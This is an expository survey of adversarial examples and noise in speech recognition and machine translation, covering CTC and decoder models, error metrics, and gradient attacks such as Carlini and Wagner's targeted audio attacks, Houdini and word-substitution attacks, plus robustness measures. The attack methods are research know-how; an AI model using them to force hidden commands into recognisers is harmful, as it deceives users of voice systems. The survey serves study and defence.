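# Adversarial perturbations and noise in speech recognition and machine translation

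## How recognition and translation systems work, and what an adversarial example is

Automatic speech recognition turns recorded speech into text, and machine translation turns text in one language into text in another. Both use sequence-to-sequence models, which are neural networks that map an input sequence to an output sequence whose length isn't fixed in advance. For example, a nine-word German sentence may need thirteen words in English. These models do well on clean input, but small changes to the input can ruin the output. Some changes arise in ordinary use, such as a typing error or street noise behind a phone call. Others come from an attacker who has searched for the most damaging change. A *perturbation* is a change of either kind that should leave the correct output the same.

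### From sound to frames

Speech recognisers commonly work with 16,000 measurements of air pressure a second, each a whole number between −32,768 and 32,767, so a five-second voice command is a list of 80,000 numbers. A single measurement carries almost no information about which word the speaker said, so the recogniser first cuts the waveform into short pieces, or *frames*, and measures how much energy each frame holds in each band of frequencies.

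The details vary little between systems. OpenAI's recogniser Whisper, released in 2022, used 80 frequency bands and 25-millisecond frames, with a new frame starting every 10 milliseconds (Radford, Kim and colleagues, 2022, *Robust Speech Recognition via Large-Scale Weak Supervision*). The bands follow the mel scale, which is finer at low pitches than at high ones, roughly like human hearing. Whisper processes 30 seconds of audio at a time, which gives a grid of 3,000 frames by 80 bands.

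An *encoder* then converts the frames into a sequence of vectors. In most current systems it is a Transformer, a network in which every position can draw on every other, so the vector for a moment of hiss also reflects the vowels on either side of it. There are two main ways to turn these vectors into letters. Meta's *Omnilingual ASR* (2025) offers both, with the same kind of speech encoder. One is a single linear layer that uses connectionist temporal classification (CTC), and the other is a second Transformer that writes the transcript piece by piece.

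### CTC: one label for every frame

Speech recognition systems are trained on recordings and their transcripts, which do not show which frame contains which letter. No simple rule can match letters to frames, because people speak at different speeds. CTC, which *CR-CTC* (2024) credits to Graves and colleagues in 2006, avoids the need for a known match by considering every possible assignment of letters to frames.

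At each frame the network outputs a probability for every character and for one extra symbol, the blank, written ε, which means that the frame adds no new character. (*Speech Recognition with Deep Recurrent Neural Networks* (2013), an early application, used phonemes instead of characters.) A choice of one label per frame is called an *alignment*. To turn an alignment into text, the system merges identical neighbours and then deletes the blanks. *Audio Adversarial Examples* (Carlini and Wagner, 2018) gives the alignment "a a b ε ε b" as an example. Merging leaves "a b ε b", and deleting the blank leaves "a b b". Without blanks to separate repeated letters, "a a b b b b" would reduce to "a b", and the system could not output both l's in "hello".

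Write yₜ(k) for the probability that the network gives to label k at frame t. The probability of a phrase p, given audio x with n frames, is then

P(p | x) = Σ y₁(π₁) · y₂(π₂) · … · yₙ(πₙ)

where the sum runs over every alignment π₁ … πₙ that reduces to p. Training minimises the negative logarithm of this quantity, the CTC loss. The sum looks hopeless to compute. For 100 frames and 50 letters it has on the order of 10⁴⁰ terms, by a formula in Hannun (2017), in *Sequence Modeling With CTC*. But two partial alignments that have reached the same point of the phrase at the same frame have the same possible futures, so an algorithm can merge them and carry only their total forward. That makes the computation cheap. It also leaves the loss differentiable, which matters to attackers as much as to engineers.

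Given the audio, a CTC model predicts each frame's label independently of the other labels. In Hannun's example, a speaker says "triple A", which can also be transcribed as "AAA". If the first letter is "A", the next should almost certainly be another "A", and if it is "t", the next should be "r". A CTC layer can't express that dependence. CTC alignments also run strictly forward in time and can't produce more symbols than there are frames. Both restrictions suit speech, but they rule out basic CTC for translation, where the last word of a translated sentence may correspond to the second word of the original.

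### A decoder: each token from those before it

The alternative is a *decoder*, which produces the output one unit (one *token*) at a time. It assigns an output y₁ … yₘ the probability

P(y | x) = P(y₁ | x) · P(y₂ | y₁, x) · … · P(yₘ | y₁ … yₘ₋₁, x)

so every prediction depends on the input and on all the text so far. Whisper's decoder starts from a few marker tokens that state the language, the task (transcribing or translating) and whether to include timestamps. It then predicts the words, and finally a marker that ends the transcript. A decoder of this kind is a language model with audio attached, and it can go on producing fluent text when the audio gives it little to go on.

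Both methods are widely used. In *Open ASR Leaderboard*, Srivastav, Zheng and colleagues (2025) report that, as of March 2026, 44 of the open models on their public ranking had a Transformer decoder, including 12 built on a large language model, while 26 used CTC. Another 8 used transducers, which extend CTC with a small network that takes earlier labels into account. Models with decoders trade speed for accuracy. On five European languages, the largest Omnilingual ASR model with a decoder made 4.4 errors per hundred words and ran at 21 times real time, compared with 5.8 errors and 155 times real time for its CTC counterpart. Much of the early research on audio attacks targeted CTC systems, and its results may not carry over to models with decoders.

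### Translation and subword tokens

Translation systems have no acoustic stage, but their text must be split into units. A vocabulary of whole words fails on names, compounds and other words absent from the training text, while single letters make sequences long and slow to process. The usual compromise is the *subword token*, a piece of a word from a learned vocabulary. *Neural Machine Translation of Rare Words with Subword Units* (Sennrich, Haddow and Birch, 2015) builds this vocabulary by adapting byte pair encoding, a compression method. The algorithm starts with single characters and merges the most frequent adjacent pair in the training text into a new symbol, repeating this step tens of thousands of times.

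Their toy vocabulary, learned from "low", "lowest", "newer" and "wider", contains the pieces "low" and "er". The unseen word "lower" therefore splits into "low" + "er", two units the model knows. If a typing error swaps two letters to give "lwoer", the same merges produce "l" + "w" + "o" + "er". What a human reader sees as one slip gives the model four tokens instead of two and removes "low", the token that carried the meaning.

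An encoder turns the source tokens into vectors, and a decoder generates the translation. At each step the decoder computes a new weighted sum of the encoder's vectors, so a German verb at the end of a clause can draw on an English verb near the start. *Did Translation Models Get More Robust Without Anyone Even Noticing?* (Peters and Martins, 2024) describes the more recent alternative, which has no separate encoder. A large language model (LLM), a decoder trained on huge amounts of general text, receives the source sentence as part of its prompt and continues with the translation. *UvA-MT's Participation in the WMT26 General Translation Shared Task* (Wu, Troshin and colleagues, 2026) describes an entry to WMT, the yearly machine translation competition, that used general-purpose commercial LLMs for all 23 language directions. Each of two models translated a text and then revised its latest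 version seven times, and an LLM judge compared the candidates in pairs to choose the final translation.

### Choosing one output

All these models produce probabilities, and *decoding* uses them to search for a single output. Greedy decoding takes the most probable option at every step. It is fast but can go wrong in two ways.

With CTC, greedy decoding can miss the most probable transcript because one transcript can have many alignments. Suppose a clip has two frames, and in each the network gives "a" a probability of 0.4 and the blank (ε) 0.6. Greedy decoding picks the blank twice, an alignment with probability 0.36, and returns an empty transcript. But three alignments reduce to "a": "a a" (0.16), "a ε" (0.24) and "ε a" (0.24). Their probabilities add up to 0.64, so "a" is the more probable transcript.

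A decoder can commit to a token too early. Suppose "The" has probability 0.6 as the first token and its best continuation has probability 0.5, so the pair scores 0.30. Starting with "A" at 0.4 and continuing at 0.9 scores 0.36, but greedy decoding misses this pair because it has already chosen "The".

Beam search reduces both problems by keeping several candidates, five in most of Peters and Martins's experiments. At each step it extends all of them and then discards the weakest. The CTC version adds up the scores of alignments that lead to the same text, and can also include a separate language model's score. Beam search may still miss the best output because it examines only a tiny part of the possibilities.

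### Scoring the output

The dominant measure in speech recognition is the word error rate (WER). It is the smallest number of word substitutions, deletions and insertions needed to turn the correct transcript into the output, divided by the number of words in the correct transcript. If a user says "turn the kitchen light off" and the recogniser outputs "turn the chicken light", it has substituted "chicken" for "kitchen" and deleted "off". Two errors in five words give a WER of 40%. Because insertions also count, the WER can exceed 100% if the recogniser adds enough words.

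WER gives every word the same weight and counts every difference in spelling or format as an error. Radford and colleagues found that standardising the text first, so that differences such as contractions don't count as errors, cut the measured WER by up to half on some datasets. Srivastav and colleagues also remove punctuation, capitals and filler words before calculating WER. Measured this way, the best system in their ranking on short English clips averaged 5.4%, and the large version of Whisper averaged 7.4%.

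Translation has no single right answer, so its scores are less direct. Three recur in the research on robustness:

- BLEU counts how many of the output's words, and runs of two, three and four words, also occur in a human reference translation. It takes the geometric mean of the four proportions and penalises output that is too short.
- chrF does the same kind of matching on short runs of characters, and combines the share of the output that matches with the share of the reference that the output covers. A wrong word ending therefore costs less than a wrong word.
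- COMET is a neural network. It takes the source, the output and usually a reference, and predicts a quality score. Reference-free versions, such as COMET-Kiwi, do without the reference.

Word matching can miss a large change in meaning, as an example from *Seq2Sick* (Cheng, Yi and colleagues, 2018) shows. The English sentence says that a policeman helps protesters to keep an assembly in order, and the correct German translation begins "Polizist hilft Demonstranten". Replacing "hilft" (helps) with "verhaftet" (arrests) reverses the meaning. But eight of the nine words still match, as do six of the eight word pairs, five of the seven triples and four of the six four-word sequences, which gives a BLEU score of about 75 out of 100.

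The scores can also disagree. *DLUT and GTCOM's Large Language Model Based Translation System for WMT25* compared specialised encoder-decoder systems with LLMs and found a marked gap between word-matching and meaning-based scores, with the specialised systems still competitive on BLEU. Many evaluators now ask an LLM to judge translations. Lavie and colleagues (2025), in *Findings of the WMT25 Shared Task on Automated Translation Evaluation Systems*, found that LLMs ranked whole systems well but trailed the reference-based metrics on individual segments. That had changed by the 2026 round, according to figures reproduced by Tencent Hunyuan Team (2026) in *Hy-MT3*. The best LLM judge agreed with human raters slightly more than chrF did when ranking systems (0.924 against 0.890) and much more on segments (0.736 against 0.601). Wu and colleagues tested the metrics on a harder task, picking the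 best of eight translations by mostly strong systems. Versions of COMET-Kiwi succeeded 11 to 16% of the time, where chance is 12.5%. The LLM GPT-5.4, comparing candidates in pairs, succeeded 36% of the time for Russian but only 20% for Chinese. The older scores are weakest on individual sentences, which is the level at which attacks succeed or fail.

### Adversarial examples

Most early work on deliberate attacks concerned image classifiers, which assign a picture one label from a fixed list. Training such a network means computing how the loss, a number that measures its error, would change with each parameter, and adjusting the parameters slightly to lower it. An attacker can run the same calculation but keep the parameters fixed and adjust the pixels instead. Each pixel changes by an amount too small to notice, but the changes all push the output in the same direction, and over a hundred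 thousand pixels their effects add up until the label changes from "cat" to "dog".

In general form, for an input x and a change δ, the attacker solves

minimise L(x + δ) subject to size(δ) ≤ limit

The loss L is low when the attack succeeds. For images, the size of δ is often the largest change to any one pixel. The usual procedure runs the model on x + δ, computes the gradient of L with respect to δ, takes a small step to reduce L, trims δ to keep it within the size limit, and repeats. Cheng and colleagues use a common variant that replaces the hard limit with a penalty, minimising L(x + δ) + λ · R(δ), where R measures the size of the change. A small λ makes success more likely but allows a more visible change. For speech, audio samples take the place of pixels, and the CTC loss can be used as L.

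An *adversarial example* is an input that such a search has changed to make a given model fail. An *untargeted* attack needs only an error, so its loss falls as the correct output becomes less probable. A *targeted* attack must produce an output that the attacker chose. The difference matters more for sequences than for images. Carlini and Wagner point out that making a recogniser write "test sentense" for "test sentence" is technically an untargeted success but of little use. Making it write a command of the attacker's choosing is much more useful to the attacker.

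Attacks also differ in how much access the attacker has to the model. In the *white-box* setting, the attacker has the model's parameters and can compute gradients, as the procedure above requires. Anyone can attack a model with downloadable weights, such as Whisper, this way. In the *black-box* setting, the attacker has neither, as when an outsider attacks a commercial service that keeps its weights private. The attacker can then either submit many inputs and learn from the outputs, or build the attack on a different model and hope that it also works on the real one, which is called *transfer*.

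### Noise and attacks

*Natural noise* is disturbance that arises in ordinary use. *Synthetic noise* comes from a fixed or random rule that does not depend on the model. An adversarial example comes from searching for an input that makes a model err.

| | Text | Audio |
|---|---|---|
| Natural noise | Someone types "definately" in a social media post | A lorry passes during a phone call |
| Synthetic noise | A script swaps two neighbouring letters in every tenth word | A script adds random hiss at a set loudness |
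| Adversarial example | A search finds a replacement word that brings "verhaftet" into the German output | A search finds faint changes to a recording that make the recogniser output "open the front door" |

Researchers use synthetic noise because they can control it. Peters and Martins swapped, dropped, duplicated or mistyped letters in 10% to 100% of the words in a test set, basing the mistypings on each language's keyboard layout. They could then attribute any loss of quality to one kind of error at a known rate. They also tested social media text, which is closer to what users write, but its errors are unlabeled and mixed with slang and abbreviations.

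The same string can belong to any of the three rows, since a typist, a random script and an attacker's search could each produce "lwoer". The rows differ in how the change came about, and therefore in what a test can establish. Testing with natural or synthetic noise gives an estimate of how often a model fails under particular conditions. A successful search proves that a damaging input exists, though such inputs may be rare in ordinary use. If the search fails, that proves little, because a better search might have found one.

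## Why attacking a sequence model differs from attacking an image classifier

An attack on an image classifier relies on tiny changes to pixels and on a network that directly outputs the probability of each label. Text can't be changed by such tiny amounts. Speech recognisers and translators also search for their output among a vast number of possible sequences, and scores such as word error rate have no useful gradient. Attackers have found ways around each obstacle, and how well these work helps show whether sequence models are harder to fool or only harder to attack with methods made for images.

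### Text: a gradient step lands between words

A translation model turns each source token into a vector, its *embedding*, usually of a few hundred numbers. An attacker with the model's parameters can compute the gradient of a loss with respect to this vector and shift it slightly. But the vocabulary has only tens of thousands of embeddings, spread sparsely through the vector space, so the shifted vector almost never matches one and the attacker has no corresponding word to type. The attacker must instead search among actual tokens, a discrete optimisation problem that *Detecting egregious responses in neural sequence-to-sequence models* (2018) calls the biggest algorithmic challenge in attacking text models.

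Cheng and colleagues tried to force chosen keywords into the output of a headline-writing model by optimising word vectors freely, then replacing each with the vector of the nearest real word. This failed on all 100 texts. The free search moves into regions with few or no words, so the nearest word can be far from the vector that worked, and substituting it undoes the attack.

It works better to use the gradient to rank real words. If an attacker replaces the word at position i, with vector wᵢ, by another word with vector w, the loss L changes by approximately

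(w − wᵢ) · ∇ᵢL

where ∇ᵢL is the gradient at that position. Michel, Li and colleagues (2019), in *On Evaluation of Adversarial Perturbations for Sequence-to-Sequence Models*, use this formula to score every vocabulary word at every position after a single gradient computation. For a ten-word sentence and their vocabulary of 40,000 words, that means 400,000 candidate substitutions. The formula treats the loss as a straight line between the two vectors, which is doubtful for words that lie far apart. Restricting the choice to each word's ten nearest neighbours makes the approximation safer. Subword models add a complication, because a changed word may split into different tokens from the ones for which the attacker computed the gradient.

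Changes to text are hard to hide because a reader can usually see a single swapped word or letter. Text also lacks an accepted measure of distance comparable to the largest change to any one pixel in an image. Counting changed words is inadequate because one word can reverse a sentence's meaning. Michel and colleagues give the example of "he's very friendly" and "he's very adversarial". If a translation system's output changes to match the new meaning, the system has made no mistake.

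### Audio: a small change can still be heard

Audio samples are fine-grained enough to treat as continuous, so gradient steps work directly. The difficulty is keeping the changes inaudible. *Imperceptible, Robust, and Targeted Adversarial Examples for Automatic Speech Recognition* (Qin, Carlini and colleagues, 2019) reports that an attack on an image can succeed with changes too small to alter a pixel's stored 8-bit brightness. On speech, Carlini and Wagner's perturbations peaked on average 31 decibels below the recording, roughly the difference between the background noise of a quiet room and a person talking, and perturbations that quiet can still be audible.

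Qin and colleagues recruited 80 people online to listen to such clips through headphones. Hearing one clip at a time, listeners reported background noise in 66% of Carlini and Wagner's clips and 19% of the originals. When they compared an altered clip with its original, they judged the two identical 24% of the time, against 85% for two copies of the same file. Qin and colleagues then built an attack that drops the limit on amplitude and instead keeps the change below the *masking threshold*, the level below which a louder sound at a nearby frequency makes it inaudible. Listeners reported noise in 23% of those clips, which was not statistically different from the rate for the originals, and judged 76% of pairs identical. A limit on peak amplitude, borrowed from image research, therefore allows some changes that people can hear and rules out some that they would not notice.

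### A vast output space and a search through it

Classifiers trained on ImageNet, a standard image collection, commonly choose among 1,000 labels. A decoder with a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens can produce about 10⁹⁴ different outputs of 20 tokens. An untargeted attack has more chances to cause an error when the output is long. Cheng and colleagues call such attacks trivial and report a 100% success rate for their own method. A targeted attack is harder because it must produce one particular sequence out of all those possible, and some sequences may be unreachable. Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2017), who attacked an image-captioning network in *Attacking Visual Language Grounding with Adversarial Examples*, note that such a network can't write a passive sentence if it saw none in training.

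Decoding is a further obstacle, because neither greedy decoding nor beam search has a useful derivative. Attackers therefore leave the search out of the optimization and raise the probability of the text they want. For a model with a decoder, they feed in the target's tokens and make each next one more probable. If every target token becomes the most probable one after the target tokens before it, greedy decoding produces the whole target.

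An attack that works against greedy decoding can fail against beam search, because beam search may find another sequence with a higher total score. This also happens in CTC systems. Carlini and Wagner tuned one version of their attack to greedy decoding, which lowered the average perturbation from 31 to 38 decibels below the recording. When they decoded the same clips with beam search, the transcripts often resembled the target but did not match it.

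An untargeted attack on a decoder faces another problem, because each token depends on those before it. Michel and colleagues maximise

Σ log(1 − P(yₜ | y₁ … yₜ₋₁, x′))

where x′ is the altered sentence and y₁ … yₘ the correct translation. Each term measures how likely an error is at step t if every earlier token was right. After the first real error that condition no longer holds. The decoder continues from its own wrong token, and the rest of the sentence may go somewhere the loss never described. For an attacker who only wants damage, this can be a bonus. In one of Cheng and colleagues' examples, replacing "asia" with "lynn" in a news text changed the headline from "asia 's leaders are a man of the world" to "a vision for the world".

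When each word depends on the words before it, the attack is harder for someone who wants certain keywords but doesn't mind where they appear, because the preceding words are unknown. Chen and colleagues reran the captioner every five steps of the attack and used its latest caption as the preceding text. CTC systems avoid the problem because their labels do not depend on one another.

### Surrogate losses and Houdini

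An attacker who wants to ruin a transcript would ideally maximise its word error rate (WER), but WER is based on a count of errors. A small change to an audio sample almost always leaves the transcript unchanged, so the gradient is zero. Occasionally a word changes and WER jumps, and there the gradient is undefined. Attackers therefore use a *surrogate loss*, a smooth quantity that should rise and fall with WER.

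For speech recognition, the CTC loss is the natural objective for an attack to maximise, but *Houdini* (Cisse, Neverova and colleagues, 2017) points out that there is no known guarantee that it tracks word error rate. For example, the loss rises when a recogniser becomes much less certain of a correct transcript, even if it still gets every word right.

Their alternative, also called Houdini, puts the WER inside the loss. Let y be the correct transcript, ŷ a wrong one, and g(x, y) the model's score for y given audio x. For a CTC model, the usual sum over alignments supplies this score. The loss to maximise is

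L = P(γ > g(x, y) − g(x, ŷ)) · WER(ŷ, y)

where γ is a random number from the standard normal distribution. The first factor is close to 0 when the model strongly prefers the correct transcript, one half when the two tie, and close to 1 when it strongly prefers the wrong one. L therefore never exceeds the WER and approaches it as the model comes to favour ŷ.

The WER enters only as a fixed multiplier, so the attacker doesn't have to differentiate it. The gradient raises the score of ŷ and lowers the score of y by the same amount, e^(−d²/2) · WER(ŷ, y) / √(2π), where d is the difference between the two scores. For a given d, the gradient is larger when ŷ has more wrong words. Normally ŷ is the model's current output, but if that output is still correct, its WER and the gradient are both zero, and the attacker has to supply a wrong transcript instead. In their untargeted speech experiments,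 Cisse and colleagues used "Forty Two" for every clip.

Cisse and colleagues attacked a CTC speech recogniser on 2,620 audiobook clips. Before the attack, its word error rate on these clips was 12%. The conference version of their paper gives the full comparison.

| Limit on the size of the change (ε) | WER when maximising the CTC loss | WER with Houdini |
|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 20% | 46.5% |
| 0.1 | 29.8% | 66.5% |
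| 0.2 | 51% | 85.4% |
| 0.3 | 68% | 96.1% |

At the smallest limit on the size of the change, listeners correctly told altered clips from originals 54% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. The choice of loss more than doubled the damage for the same size of change. Even at the largest limit, only 12% of characters were wrong, so much of the damage was misspelling and was less severe than the word error rate suggests. One transcript of "a great saint saint Francis Xavier" came out as "i great sinkt shink t frimsuss avir".

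Targeted attacks were less successful and came close only when the target sounded like the original. With "a green thank saint frenzier" as the target for the same clip, the recogniser produced "a green thanked saint fredstus savia". When the target sounded very different from the original, the output tended to be wrong but did not resemble the target. Cisse and colleagues concluded that targeted attacks are much harder on speech systems than on vision systems.

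The following year, Carlini and Wagner used the ordinary CTC loss and reached every target they tried. They ran up to 5,000 gradient steps, computing each gradient through the whole system back to the raw audio samples. In a targeted attack, once the CTC loss is low enough that the target's probability exceeds one half, no other transcript can be more probable.

### One gradient step on audio

The *fast gradient sign method* is the simplest gradient attack. It makes a single step,

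x′ = x − ε · sign(∇L)

which changes every pixel, or every audio sample, by the same amount ε in whichever direction lowers the loss. Goodfellow and colleagues, who introduced the method for images, took its success as evidence that neural networks behave almost linearly near any given input. If the slope of the loss stays constant, the attacker needs to compute it only once.

Carlini and Wagner tested single-step attacks on speech. One step could make the recogniser get something wrong, but it did not work for producing a chosen sentence. To see why, they plotted the CTC loss for a target sentence along two straight lines from the original recording. One line followed the fast gradient direction, and the other led to an adversarial example they had already found with many small steps. Along the fast gradient direction, the loss fell more steeply at first but soon levelled off. Along the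 other line, it fell more slowly but kept falling until it dropped below about 10, where the recogniser output the target.

They attribute this to two sources of non-linearity: the preprocessing that turns the waveform into frequency bands, and the recurrent layers that follow, which carry a state forward from frame to frame. At 50 frames a second, a five-second clip updates that state 250 times, and each update makes the relation between input and output a little less linear. A gradient computed at the original recording soon becomes inaccurate as the input changes, so an attack has to keep recomputing it. An untargeted attack can succeed in one step because changing a single uncertain letter may need only a small change to the input.

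The explanation is plausible, but Carlini and Wagner did not test the preprocessing and the recurrent layers separately, and they describe their evidence as preliminary. The length of the target may also contribute, since producing a whole new sentence requires many frames to change together. The plateau is a limit of the one-step method, not a defence, because their iterative attack succeeded against the same recogniser.

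### Are sequence models intrinsically more robust?

Cheng and colleagues answer yes. Their argument has two premises and a conclusion:

- The input is discrete. The smallest possible change is a whole word or letter, which people can notice, whereas an image can change everywhere by an invisible amount.
- The output space is almost infinite. If each sequence counts as a label, the attacker's chosen sequence takes up almost none of the space to be searched.
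- Sequence-to-sequence models are therefore intrinsically more robust than image classifiers.

Not all sequence models take discrete input such as text. The input to speech recognition, one of the applications that Cheng and colleagues list, is effectively continuous. Even in text, discreteness makes a change easier to see but no less harmful. In *Quantifying and Understanding Adversarial Examples in Discrete Input Spaces*, Kuleshov, Nikishin and colleagues (2021) applied one simple search to sentiment and DNA sequence classifiers and consistently found adversarial examples. They attribute these to spurious correlations between single tokens and labels, a weakness they consider specific to discrete inputs.

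The size of the output space is a weaker explanation. Carlini and Wagner paired 100 recordings with ten wrong transcripts each and succeeded on all 1,000 pairs. Qin and colleagues attacked a recogniser with a decoder, using a full sentence as the target for each of 1,000 recordings, and succeeded on all of them. Both studies counted an attack as successful only if the output matched the target exactly.

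Carlini and Wagner found that each extra character in the target transcript requires a perturbation about 0.1 decibels louder. Their recogniser writes 26 letters and the space, so ten more characters multiply the number of possible transcripts by about 200 trillion but require a perturbation only about one decibel louder. The number of possible transcripts has so little effect because a gradient search follows the slope towards a single transcript instead of trying them one by one.

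Image captioning separates the two premises, because its input is an ordinary image and its output is a sentence. Four of the five people who wrote Seq2Sick had already worked with Hongge Chen on an attack on captioning, and that paper makes the same argument about the output space. Yet Chen and colleagues obtained the exact caption they had chosen for 95.8% of 1,000 images, with changes too small to see. The model was able to produce these target captions, since it had generated them for other images. *Fooling Vision and Language Models Despite Localization and Attention Mechanism* (2017) reports success on more than 97% of caption-image pairs with another captioner, but it counted approximate matches as successes.

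Chen and colleagues still hold that captioners are inherently harder to attack than classifiers. They took images that always fooled the captioner's image-recognition network and gave them to the full captioner. A word related to the false label appeared in only 22% or 35% of the captions, depending on the attack. But these attacks were designed only to fool the recognition network, and the attack that was designed to change the caption nearly always worked. The experiment is good evidence that attackers need a different loss for captioners, but weak evidence that captioners resist attack.

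Other failed attacks should be interpreted with the same caution. Targeted speech attacks seemed very hard in 2017, but they succeeded every time in 2018. Rounding to the nearest word never forced a keyword into a headline. Cheng and colleagues' own method, which uses only real words at every step, forced a single target keyword into the headline for 99.8% of texts from the same collection.

In a later paper, *Scaling Laws for Adversarial Attacks on Language Model Activations*, Fort (2023) proposes a better version of the argument, in which an attack's success depends on how much of the input the attacker controls relative to how much output the attacker wants to dictate. He tested this on small language models by forcing them to continue a text with a chosen string of random tokens, either by changing the embedding vectors freely or by only swapping tokens.

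In a model with 70 million parameters, an attacker who controlled a single vector could dictate about 24 output tokens, while one who swapped tokens needed about eight input tokens for each output token. The vector gave the attacker far more bits to control, since 512 numbers at 16 bits each hold 8,192 bits, while a choice among 50,000 tokens holds only about 16. Per bit the attacker controlled, the two attacks were about equally strong, within a factor of two or three. Across the main family of models tested, which had up to 2.8 billion parameters, dictating one bit of output by changing vectors took between 15 and 25 bits of input.

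Speech recognisers resemble image classifiers in that their input holds far more information than their output. A second of audio, at 16 bits a sample, holds 256,000 bits, while Carlini and Wagner's recogniser can output at most 50 characters in that time, or about 240 bits. Keeping the perturbation quiet reduces the attacker's advantage but leaves plenty of it. A translation system's input is roughly as long as its output, and the attacker can change only a few words before the source becomes a different sentence, so forcing the system to produce a whole translation of the attacker's choice should be hard.

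The two premises thus support each other for text, but only against attackers who want a particular output, not those who would accept any error. Fort's evidence is also indirect, since he tested no translators, used random strings as targets and set no limit on how visible the change could be. He also warns that attackers regain a continuous input when a language model takes in images or other media as vectors instead of tokens, even if it outputs only text.

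## How robustness is measured

A speech recogniser can handle street noise well and still fail on almost every recording an attacker has altered. Whether it counts as robust depends on which changes the test includes and how it scores the output, and either choice can change which of two models ranks higher.

### Average loss and worst-case loss

Robey, Chamon and colleagues (2022), in *Probabilistically Robust Learning*, give formulas for two common definitions of a model's loss under perturbation. Take a model f, an input x with correct output y, and a loss ℓ that is high when the output is wrong. Then

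L_avg = E [ E_δ∼r ℓ(f(x + δ), y) ]

L_worst = E [ max_δ∈Δ ℓ(f(x + δ), y) ]

In both formulas, the outer E is an average over test inputs. Inside it, L_avg averages over perturbations drawn at random from a distribution r, such as hiss at a fixed loudness. L_worst uses the most damaging perturbation in an allowed set Δ, such as all changes below a certain loudness. For text, x + δ stands for the edited sentence.

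Suppose a sentence has 1,000 possible one-letter typing errors, all equally likely, and three of them ruin the translation. Its average-case failure rate is 0.3% and its worst-case failure rate is 100%. If a developer makes the system handle two of those three errors correctly, the average-case rate falls to 0.1%, but the worst-case rate stays at 100%.

The average damage is easy to estimate by drawing enough random perturbations and averaging the results. Finding the maximum damage requires a search that may miss the worst perturbation, so published worst-case figures are lower bounds that depend on the attack used. In *Recent improvements of ASR models in the face of adversarial attacks*, Olivier and Raj (2022) found that Transformers withstood an untargeted gradient attack better than recurrent models did, but were more vulnerable to Carlini and Wagner's targeted attack. Testing with only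 one of these attacks would have given a misleading answer about which architecture is more robust.

Robey and colleagues propose a compromise in which an input counts as a failure only if more than a share ρ of the random perturbations break it. The sentence broken by three of 1,000 typing errors passes at a tolerance of 1% and fails at 0.1%. They ignore the rarest perturbations because a few of them may account for most of the worst-case loss, so a model trained to resist every one gives up accuracy elsewhere. They tested the idea on image classifiers.

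Worst-case perturbations can reduce accuracy far more than random noise of the same size, and geometry explains much of the difference. *Robustness of classifiers* (Fawzi, Moosavi-Dezfooli and Frossard, 2016) studies how far an input must move before a classifier changes its label. If the boundary between two labels is flat, the shortest path to it is perpendicular to the boundary. A random direction in d dimensions is almost at right angles to that path, so a step in that direction moves the input towards the boundary by only about 1/√d of the step's length. Random noise must therefore be about √d times as large as the worst-case perturbation to change the label, or about 280 times as large for a five-second clip of 80,000 samples.

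The result also holds for curved boundaries if the curvature is small enough. An attacker who can search within just a randomly chosen 1% of the dimensions needs a perturbation ten times as large as the worst-case perturbation, rather than √d times as large. The theorems cover classifiers, not models that output sequences, but measurements on speech show a similar gap.

Olivier and Raj (2022), in *There is more than one kind of robustness*, tested Whisper on audiobook clips. White noise as powerful as the speech raised the large model's word error rate (WER) from 1.6% to 32.6%. An adversarial perturbation with one ten-thousandth of the speech's power (a hundredth of its amplitude) raised it to 34.1%. They also compared the small multilingual Whisper with an ordinary Transformer recogniser trained only on audiobooks. The two had similar WERs on clean speech, 2.0% for Whisper and 2.4% for the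 Transformer. These rose to 52.0% and 89.1% in white noise, and to 75.4% and 75.9% under a faint adversarial attack. Whisper's varied training data helped greatly with random noise but hardly at all with this attack.

### Keeping the source meaning and destroying the target meaning

Both formulas assume that y is still the correct output after the change. This usually holds for quiet audio perturbations, but changing a word can change the correct translation. Michel and colleagues therefore require an attack on a translation system to preserve the meaning of the source text and destroy it in the translation, and they measure both.

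Let x be the source sentence and x̂ the altered version. Let y be the human reference translation, y_M the model's translation of x, and ŷ_M its translation of x̂. The source score s_src(x, x̂) measures how similar the two source sentences are, from 0 to 1. The target score s_tgt compares a translation with the reference on the same scale. The damage is the relative decrease in the target score,

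d_tgt = [ s_tgt(y, y_M) − s_tgt(y, ŷ_M) ] / s_tgt(y, y_M)

or 0 if the altered sentence's translation scores at least as well as the original one. Michel and colleagues recommend reporting s_src and d_tgt separately. Where a single number is necessary, they add them:

S = s_src + d_tgt

An attack counts as successful if S exceeds 1, or equivalently if d_tgt exceeds 1 − s_src, which means it has destroyed more of the target's meaning than of the source's. The threshold is 1 because two kinds of useless attack score about 1. An attack that changes nothing has s_src = 1 and d_tgt = 0, so S = 1. One that replaces the source with an unrelated sentence has s_src near 0 and d_tgt near 1, so S is again about 1.

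In the successful example, the attack swaps or repeats letters in three words of a French sentence, turning "Ils le réinvestissent directement en engageant plus de procès" into "Ilss le réinvestissent dierctement en engagaent plus de procès". A French reader would have little trouble understanding the altered sentence, but the model outputs only the French words "de plus". With chrF, which measures similarity by matching character sequences, s_src is 0.81 and d_tgt is 0.84, so S is 1.65. The d_tgt value means that the attack removed 84% of the original translation's score. That score was already low, because the model had translated the unaltered sentence as "They direct it directly by engaging more cases", where the reference has "They plow it right back into filing more troll lawsuits".

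Their example of an unsuccessful attack shows a weakness of the measure. The source "C'était en Juillet 1969" becomes "C'étiat en Jiullet 1969", and the translation changes from "This was in July 1969." to "This is. in 1969." Most people would call losing the month a serious error, yet d_tgt is 0, s_src is 0.54, and the attack counts as a failure.

The zero comes from the wording of the reference, "This is from July, 1969." The damaged output also begins with "This is", while the original translation has "This was". chrF counts matching runs of up to six characters, and these longer matches outweigh the missing "July". The original translation scores about 34 out of 100 and the damaged one about 35, and since d_tgt can't be negative, it is recorded as zero. The source score overstates the damage, because two swaps in a four-word sentence break many character sequences without hiding what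 the writer meant.

The evaluation therefore depends on how well the similarity measure tracks meaning, which Michel and colleagues checked against human ratings. People rated 900 pairs of original and altered French source sentences, divided equally among three attacks (unrestricted word substitution, substitution by one of the ten nearest words, and letter swaps) and among one, two and three changed words. They also rated 1,200 pairs of English reference translations and system outputs, including 300 outputs translated from unaltered sources. The scale ran from 0, for completely different or meaningless, to 5, for the same meaning in well-formed sentences. Two people rated each pair, and a third decided when they disagreed.

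| Correlation with human ratings | BLEU | METEOR | chrF |
|---|---|---|---|
| French source sentences | 0.415 | 0.440 | 0.586 |
| English translations | 0.357 | 0.478 | 0.497 |

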